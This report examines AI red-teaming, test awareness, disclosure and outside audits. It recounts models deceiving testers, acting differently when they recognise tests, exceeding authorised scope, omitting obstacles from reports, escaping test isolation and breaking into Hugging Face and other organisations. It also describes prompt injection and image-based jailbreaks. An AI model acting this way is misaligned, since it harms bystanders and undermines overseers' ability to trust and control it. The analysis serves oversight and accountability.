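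Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's reasoning or internal activity so that it treats a situation as more or less like a test:

- Schoen and colleagues, in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).
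- Anthropic suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts.
- Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed in size and even direction between models.
- Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

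These results need not conflict, because the experiments used different models and different kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. So a model may be good at recognising tests without behaving differently in them. But testers can't assume this of a new model. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

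Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easily a model recognises each test and publish the figure next to the result. This would help readers interpret failures as well as clean results, since a model might misbehave because it recognises that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Such a failure would still be real, but it would be a less reliable guide to what the model does when its actions have real consequences.

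## Does red-teaming reduce harm?

A red-team finding reduces harm only if somebody changes the system because of it and the change works. Suppose a tester shows that an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages. The response can go wrong at any of several steps. Engineers have to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is, choose a fix and test the repaired product. After that, they have to watch for the failure to return and check that the fix hasn't made the assistant refuse ordinary requests.

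### From a finding to a fix

A red-team finding can reduce harm only if it reaches people who can act on it. This is fairly easy for a company's own red team, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that outsiders often don't know where to send a report. They compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases, and found that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may have to fill in a separate form for each company, because recipients rarely pass reports on. As a result, one developer may fix a weakness that others never hear about.

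Engineers also need enough detail to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and from where. The same Claude model may be available on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. An engineer who tries the attack on the wrong version may conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

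An engineer who tests the right version can still get a misleading result by chance. An attack that works once in 50 attempts, on average, will probably fail every time in a run of 20. So 20 failed attempts after a repair would be the most likely result even if the repair had done nothing.

Engineers can't fix everything at once, so they rank findings by severity. The ranking depends partly on whether they consider the harm to one user or to everyone the system affects. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues wanted reporting forms to distinguish between the two. A slight bias against some applicants may look trivial in a single conversation, but it matters a good deal if thousands of employers use the product to sort job applications.

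The next step is to choose a remedy. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several. For the email assistant, the developer could train the model to ignore instructions in messages, filter suspicious text, stop displaying links from strangers, or require the user's approval before the assistant acts. Training might fail against unfamiliar wording, but the approval step would still give the user a chance to stop the attack. However, users who have to approve fifty actions a day may stop reading them.

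### Patching an example and removing a weakness

The quickest fix is to block the reported example, for instance by adding its wording to a filter. This stops exact copies of the attack, but an attacker may get around the block just by rephrasing it. To remove the weakness itself, developers have to find out why the attack worked and fix the cause.

Microsoft's red team found a weakness of this kind in a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but it often complied when they placed the instructions on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed this to insufficient safety training. A filter that recognised the testers' image would have left the model just as vulnerable to other images. Further training on many such images might have made it refuse the request whether it was typed or shown in an image.

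A good retest therefore includes both the original attack and attacks the developers haven't seen. Even then, a model may pass and still have a closely related problem. For example, in the test OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked a system outside its permitted scope, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite result when it tested in a simulation whether the models would attack suppliers of open-source software. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it thought the action was harmless.

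These results can both be correct. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in the institute's test, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The institute's results in the Astra system card also show that the wording of the instructions greatly affects the rate. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the older model also ran without production safeguards in OpenAI's test, so safeguards alone don't explain why Astra looked better in one test and worse in the other. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had made Astra much less likely to repeat one kind of overreach without removing the general tendency to overreach.

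Comparing a new model with an old one also requires running the same test on both. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of releasing Astra, then added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card, according to OpenAI's change log. Without those results, readers comparing Astra with the next model could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

### Recurrence and over-refusal

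A weakness can return because developers keep changing their models. For example, training that makes a model more persistent at difficult tasks may also make it less likely to stop when it reaches a limit. Rerunning old attacks catches some of these regressions before release, but developers also have to monitor the product afterwards. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have Astra use tools, and acknowledged that this took significant computing power.

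Monitoring reduces harm only if somebody acts quickly enough, because a fast program can do a lot in a few hours. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

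A remedy can also do harm by blocking legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a new filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the danger is a biological weapon, but it would not be if the filter mostly stopped rude jokes and also turned away people such as nurses asking about overdoses.

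Developers should therefore retest both attacks and harmless requests that resemble the forbidden material. A filter for questions about poisons is unlikely to block a request for a cake recipe, so developers learn very little from a low refusal rate on recipes. Questions from toxicology students would be a better test.

### Fixes after government tests in 2025

The whole process can work. The best-known examples come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both in September 2025.

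The US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. An intruder who combined them with an attack on the model itself could have taken control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change its software, policy enforcement or filter training.

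Anthropic's account includes a clear case of a developer removing a weakness instead of patching one example of it. Government testers had found a general way to disguise harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. The company said it responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

These accounts are good evidence that outside testers can find serious weaknesses that a developer has missed, and that developers sometimes act on them quickly. The evidence that the fixes worked is weaker because it comes mainly from the companies that made them. Outsiders can't repeat the attacks, since the companies described them only in general terms to avoid helping anyone use them. Nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same weaknesses, so the amount of harm the fixes prevented is also unknown.

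A claim about a past incident can be just as hard to check. OpenAI wrote that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its own agents had carried out the attack.

### Whether testing changes release decisions

If a fix isn't good enough, a developer can delay or cancel the release. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six cases of red-teaming and found none that had led to a delay or cancellation. They suspected that conflicts of interest would keep internal testers from recommending either.

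OpenAI provided a counterexample in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

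According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A company that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have seen an improvement.

The decision shows that a developer's own tests can lead it to hold back a major product. It is weaker evidence about red-teaming in particular, because the press reports describe "internal tests" without making clear how much of the testing involved people attacking the model, and some of the failures could have appeared in ordinary work.

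OpenAI also had reasons besides public safety to withhold the model. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and business customers would soon have complained. The company was under close scrutiny after several incidents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for slower AI development. A company might decide differently about a model that served its customers well but harmed other people.

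Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI announced the decision and that a named executive gave reasons for it, but they couldn't check those reasons. None of these press reports includes a test score or the threshold the model had to meet, so readers can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether earlier models had met the same threshold. OpenAI publishes its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page, which is devoted to deployed models, not shelved ones. A company that cancels a release may therefore disclose less about the model than if it had released it.

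OpenAI didn't hold back every model in the 6.1 series. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, reports test results for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

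OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The card has a section on this problem, headed "Blocker Deception". The model's resistance to jailbreaks also declined at first, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses. It showed more signs of recognising tests, so its good results deserve less trust than the same results from GPT-6 Astra would.

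Failing to mention an obstacle is not necessarily as bad as giving a false account of one's actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be much more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests to judge whether seven weeks of work had fixed the problem that stopped its October release. The delay may have made users safer, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

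### Harms that red teams reach poorly

Red-teaming works best when a tester can quickly provoke and recognise a failure. Some harms never appear as a single bad answer, and better testers or faster repairs won't help much with these.

Harms from long use are one example. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year may withdraw from friends, and a programmer who relies on one may lose the ability to work without it, even if every answer was acceptable. Developers can partly imitate such users, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra with simulated users in conversations about mental health, but a simulated user can't grow lonelier over a year. A field study can follow real people for months and compare them with similar people who use the product less or not at all. Random assignment would make the comparison more convincing, because lonely people may choose to use chatbots more. But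 a newer model may come out before such a study ends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Other harms arise because many firms rely on the same model. Suppose ten employers use different screening programs, and each program wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in ten. A red team at any one employer would find the same error rate in both situations. Detecting the difference requires a sector-wide impact assessment, in which someone records which model each firm uses and looks at what happens to applicants across all the firms.

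Incident monitoring can also reveal shared failures, because reports from unconnected firms may point to the same model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that tracks incidents, which have done harm, and hazards, which might. Its entry on Astra's release, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), notes that nobody had reported harm from the release but the model was capable of causing it. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. A monitor that relies on news coverage will tend to miss harms that journalists don't notice, such as a loan applicant's unexplained rejection, so it also needs reports from users and firms.

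Environmental harm has even less to do with what a red team does. Most of it comes from training and ordinary use, when the system is working as intended, although a tester might find a prompt that wastes electricity by making a model run for an unusually long time. An environmental impact assessment would add up the electricity, water and equipment used over the system's life, and compare the total with that of a smaller model or no model at all. Much of the necessary data belongs to developers and data centre owners.

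Red teams also tend to miss harms to groups that have no members on the team. Feffer and colleagues point out that marginalised people may suffer most from unexpected outputs, and that involving them directly is difficult but possible. One speaker of a minority language may help a team recognise insults in it, but can't speak for everyone who uses it. Researchers can learn more by working with a community where its members encounter the system, such as at a benefits office, and letting them help decide what counts as harm. They can also interview people who gave up on the service because it failed them, since neither the red team's results nor the company's records of current users would include their experiences.

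## What can outsiders not check when testing is private?

Suppose a company announces that its red team spent 400 hours attacking a new model before release and found no critical vulnerabilities. That could be true even if the team attacked a version from two months earlier and spent most of its time provoking insults. It could also be true if the team obtained instructions for a nerve agent but rated the finding "high" instead of "critical" because the attack took a whole afternoon. In either case, customers would think the model safer than the test showed.

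The missing facts are in the company's files, so reading the announcement more carefully wouldn't reveal them. The table lists six points at which a private test can mislead in this way, and the record needed to check each one.

| What outsiders can't check | How a true statement can mislead | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version the team tested | The company changed the model or its filters after the test | The identifier of the tested version, the safeguards switched on, and a log of changes up to release |
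| Which risks the team chose | The team tested for harms it expected to be rare | The plan as it stood before testing, including risks the team considered and left out |
| How long and how hard testers tried | "Six months of testing" may mean one afternoon a week | Hours worked, attempts made, and computing power and money spent |
| Which findings the company left out | The report describes three problems the company fixed and omits a fourth it didn't | A numbered list of all findings, with the date and outcome of each |
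| How the company judged severity | Nothing was "critical" because the company reserved the word for mass deaths | The scale as written before the test, with the testers' own ratings next to the final ones |
| Whether the fix worked | Engineers blocked the reported prompt but not a rewording of it | Results of the old attack and of new ones against the released version |

The record of which version was tested needs constant updating, because an accurate claim about a product can go out of date even when the model stays the same. OpenAI told NIST that it red-teams ChatGPT again when it changes the product's interface, even if it hasn't changed the model, according to an appendix to the study by Feffer and colleagues. This is good practice, since a new feature such as file uploads may give attackers a new way in.

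Outsiders often know least about how much effort went into the most important tests. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only the costs of expert and automated testing were undisclosed, and these seem to have had more time and computing power than crowdworkers. Developers rely on experts to test for dangers such as biological weapons, so readers can't tell how thorough those tests were.

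A company that reports only critical findings can shorten its report by narrowing its definition of "critical". For example, Anthropic's statement that it found no critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5 informs only readers who know what would have counted as critical. They would learn more if they also knew how many findings were rated one level lower.

The company would write all six records itself, so an outside auditor might still have to check them. Even without an auditor, the records would make concealment harder. At present a company can hide a finding by not mentioning it. If it had to publish the number of findings and the outcome of each, it could hide one only by making a false statement, which an employee could later expose.

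### How much developers disclose

In late 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the average score was 41. Developers were more open about the rules for their customers than about their own testing, earning 69 per cent of the points for acceptable use policies but only 37 per cent for model safeguards and 32 per cent for risks and risk testing.

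OpenAI and Anthropic each scored four out of five points on safeguards, much better than average. They earned these points for disclosing which safeguards they used, which risks these addressed, how well they worked and how the company protected the model from theft. None of the 13 developers earned the fifth point, which required publishing the code and prompts needed to repeat the safeguard tests, so outsiders could not check the results of even the most open companies.

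These scores are for models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Much of the fall in the average from 58 in 2024 may be due to harder questions, because Wan and colleagues changed most of the indicators, leaving only nine as they were, and made several stricter.

Companies' willingness to take part gives clearer evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), nine companies received scores in both 2024 and 2025. All nine prepared their own reports in the first year, but only seven did in the second, so the researchers had to gather the information about Anthropic and Mistral themselves. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part. One unnamed company said its team was too busy.

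The Index also shows that companies sometimes answer specific questions. After the researchers sent companies their draft scores, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures and the average score rose by nearly ten points, so some of the missing information was evidently not secret.

The other set of grades covers developers' promises. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

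The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young industry, and a company may do more than its framework promises. But a company that matched its peers' best score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more just by matching what competitors have already promised.

The detailed scores show why outsiders struggle to judge severity or the choice of risks. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. Many also said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so if they carried on, nobody could show that they had broken a promise.

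### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their testing private. The most urgent is that attackers can use published attacks. Someone who reads about a flaw in a web browser usually needs some skill to exploit it, and users can install an update. With a jailbreak, an attacker may only have to copy and paste text, which may work on several companies' models, including openly available ones that nobody can recall. If the jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon, a single success could be disastrous. Attackers can learn from even a vague description that a method exists and is worth looking for.

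This is a conclusive reason to withhold the text of a dangerous attack, and sometimes even the type of attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. It is a weak reason to withhold how many people searched, for how long and at what cost. Feffer and colleagues say that figures for different mixes of experts and automation could help others decide where to spend their money. They also say that publishing all the data from an exercise might overwhelm readers, which is another reason to prefer a short account of scope, effort and results.

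Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the significant risks that a company didn't test, but such a list could also show attackers promising targets. How much it would help them depends on how detailed it is. If a company says that it tested its chatbot's refusals only in English, an attacker learns only what he could have found out in minutes by typing in Arabic, while a hospital in Cairo learns that it should run its own tests before buying. If the company names a particular toxin it forgot to ask about, the attacker gains more than the hospital does. Companies could therefore publish broad gaps and keep specific ones private.

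Developers also worry that a published test will stop working. Once the questions are public, other developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores will rise without any improvement in safety. The answers need protection too. Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 to steal the answers to the ExploitGym hacking exercises (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

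Keeping a test secret stops people who don't have it from training a model on it, but a developer that writes its own private test has both the questions and the training data, so it could train on the test without outsiders knowing. Wan and colleagues found that no developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with tests of its model's abilities. A developer could keep its current questions secret and still publish the amount of overlap, the scoring rules and some retired questions.

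Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. A company that spends millions on a better test may not want to give it to competitors, and might spend less if they could copy it for free. Results for an unreleased model can reveal its abilities and likely launch date. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers withhold information about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and about training data because of copyright lawsuits.

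Neither reason applies to the number of hours a red team worked. Some companies also disclose commercially sensitive figures without obvious harm. IBM, which scored 95 on the Index, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million and broke that figure down by stage. But IBM's model is small and the company mainly serves businesses, so disclosure may harm it less than it would harm OpenAI.

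The argument about unreleased models is strong until launch and much weaker afterwards. It is also weaker for a model that can harm outsiders before release. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI had a legitimate commercial interest in keeping that model's abilities private, but Hugging Face had a stronger claim to know what had attacked it.

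The argument that private testing encourages candour resembles Wood and Duggan's warning that people may share less with a red team if they mistake it for an audit. Testers who expect journalists and lawyers to read their notes may write less down. Managers may prefer not to look for problems they would have to announce. Publication can also hurt the companies that search hardest, because a company that reports fifty failures may look worse than one that reports five.

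Anthropic's experience lends this some support. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time. The Citizen reported this under the headline *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026). A manager at another company who saw that headline might well conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents.

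Companies can keep names, conversations and draft opinions private so that people speak frankly, and still publish the number of findings and what they did about them. If every developer had to publish this information, along with how much testing it did, readers could see whether a company that reported more failures had also searched for longer. A company that publishes alone takes a bigger risk, so voluntary disclosure will probably remain patchy.

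Feffer and colleagues report that Google, in its comments to NIST, wanted guidelines on red-teaming to be "flexible" and compared AI weaknesses with ordinary security flaws. Google argued that companies needn't publish most of the weaknesses that red-teaming finds. They should publish one only if users have to act, for example by installing an update, or if it was "maliciously exploited and users or customers were affected".

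For ordinary software, this is a sensible way to avoid alarming people about flaws that the company has already fixed. For chatbots, it would keep nearly everything private, because most people use a chatbot on the company's own servers, where the company can change the model or its filters without users doing anything. The remaining trigger for disclosure is malicious exploitation, which the company may not detect and has a motive to interpret narrowly. The rule also covers only weaknesses, so a company would not have to disclose the scope, effort or cost of its testing, and one that found no weaknesses because it barely looked would have nothing to report.

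### When the public learned of the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The table shows when each event happened and when the developer and the public learned of it.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test | By May 26 | Late May | August, most fully in OpenAI's report of August 26 |
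| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | The week before disclosure | July 30 |

OpenAI detected suspicious activity linked to the break-in at Hugging Face on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and made an announcement on July 21, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. But Hugging Face had already alerted the public the week before, and people spent several days speculating about whose AI agent was responsible, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* recounts.

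OpenAI took much longer to disclose an earlier escape. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the internet by May 26, and that an internal team had noticed. OpenAI presented some of its findings at a conference in early August. In its full report, published on August 26, it acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

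OpenAI's statement of July 21 shows how much this omission mattered. The post reported that models had escaped from a test environment, which it described as a "highly isolated environment". That may have been a fair description of the design, but a reader who knew that models had also escaped in May would have been less likely to see the July escape as a freak event and more likely to ask why the tests had continued.

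Later in July, OpenAI also added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and "a few accounts" during other evaluations. The Hacker News notes that OpenAI didn't say which companies the accounts belonged to. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly, which may be enough for them, but other readers can't tell how many accounts the models entered during the other evaluations, or when.

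Outsiders had better evidence about the attack on Hugging Face itself than they usually get about a private test. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own logs and published a detailed timeline, which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's account. When a jailbreak happens in a company's laboratory, there is no outside victim with logs, so the developer's account is usually the only one.

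Anthropic says that, in response to OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the earliest dated from April and that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed them. According to The Citizen, the company halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, notified the organisations by July 27 and told the public on July 30.

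In these tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that neither it nor Irregular, the company running the tests, knew this until the week before the disclosure. For about three months, Anthropic could have honestly but wrongly described the tests as offline. Publishing its records might not have exposed the mistake, because the people writing them would have shared it, so someone would have had to inspect the test environment itself.

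Voluntary disclosure still achieved a good deal. Anthropic published unflattering details about its own models. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and it kept attacking after working out that the target was probably real. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI's investigation found a flaw in Artifactory, a widely available tool for managing software packages, and the tool's maker released a fix that other users could install.

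OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins it had missed for months. This is strong evidence that companies should not keep test failures private, because a competitor may have the same weakness. If OpenAI had announced in May that its models were getting out of their test environment, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months earlier. Whether that would have prevented any of the three break-ins depends on their exact dates.

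Google's rule would have required only some of these disclosures. It covers the Artifactory flaw, because users had to install an update. It doesn't clearly cover what Claude did, because no criminal had exploited a weakness and the three organisations harmed were bystanders rather than users of the model. Google was responding to a request from December 2023, when few people expected a model under test to attack strangers. But the case shows a gap in any rule that covers only a company's own users and customers.

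Because disclosure was voluntary, Anthropic also controlled what outsiders could learn. The company decided which runs to review and what counted as unauthorised access, so outsiders can't confirm that there were only three incidents. It didn't name the organisations, perhaps to protect them. It promised to publish a redacted transcript of the incident involving the software library and arranged for METR to review its processes.

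Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. If a developer has announced nothing since, outsiders can't tell whether it looked and found nothing, found something and didn't disclose it, or never looked.

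## Can outside evaluators supply the missing check?

Outsiders have two ways to go beyond a developer's own account of its testing. The developer can show an evaluator its confidential records and let the evaluator publish conclusions but not the confidential details. Or researchers can test a product as ordinary users. Evaluators who see the records learn much more, but the developer usually chooses them and decides what they see. Researchers who test as ordinary users need nobody's approval, but they can examine only what is on the market.

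### A plan for confidential audits

Financial auditors read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Frontier AI Auditing* for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Private auditors, commercial or non-profit, would verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would also judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

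Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor could read the raw results, rerun some of the tests, confirm that customers get the same filters, and ask who can switch them off. The developer would not have to publish any of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't settle whether such claims are true, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

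The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also look at the whole company, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and someone who tests only the products won't know it exists. OpenAI attributed much of the attack on Hugging Face to an internal model.

Since some audits go deeper than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

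- At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and reports mainly on a particular system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and considers risks across the company.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems, procedures and risks.
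- At level 4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally unfeasible for now. At level 4, for example, an auditor would have to rule out that a developer had handed over flawless logs of one training run while hiding another in a rented data centre. The auditor would therefore have to account for all the computing power the company uses without exposing its customers' data. They want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research into methods for levels 3 and 4.

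In a December 2025 survey, most outside testing fell short of even level 1. Evaluators typically had black-box access and worked under one-off confidential contracts. Their results covered only the version they tested, and developers often updated a system without giving them access to test it again. System cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and usually neither developers nor evaluators published a substantive threat model. Because participation was voluntary, evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

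Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would benefit if audits became routine. Miles Brundage runs an institute devoted to verifying and evaluating AI, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate models. They also know the obstacles at first hand.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic shows how confidential access has developed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden flaw in software they were writing for Anthropic. The report rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

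Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, along with other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, count this review among the first audits at level 1. It also illustrates that level's main weakness, since METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and METR's methods would not have withstood a developer that set out to game the review.

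When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore pursue its doubts instead of just commenting on a finished text, although the answers still came from the company under review.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which had published an argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, described the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its report. Readers could therefore see the outside reviewer's objections, which they rarely can when a company quietly corrects a draft.

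Anthropic still had considerable power over what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. They wrote that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. This is reassuring about that review, but under such terms the public sees only the reviews a company allows and may never learn that a vetoed one existed.

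Outside evaluators can work with developers without giving them a veto. Four developers took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had the right to approve the final report on the industry. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### A test between competitors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for invented facts, so they made fewer false statements but also gave fewer useful answers.

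A competitor can be a good tester because it has the necessary skills, doesn't need the other company's money, and will probably look for different failures. But two companies that test each other can also retaliate, which gives both a reason to soften their criticism. Developers are also especially reluctant to show their training methods to a rival. The exchange therefore suits tests of released models better than an examination of how a company makes decisions.

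### The pledges of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, the developers promised outside evaluators a much larger role. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

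Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why some evaluators need to work inside the company. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the final version also can't check whether the company monitors all its internal uses of a model, or how its staff respond to an alarm.

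More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
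- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers may redact only for a limited time and to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
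- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

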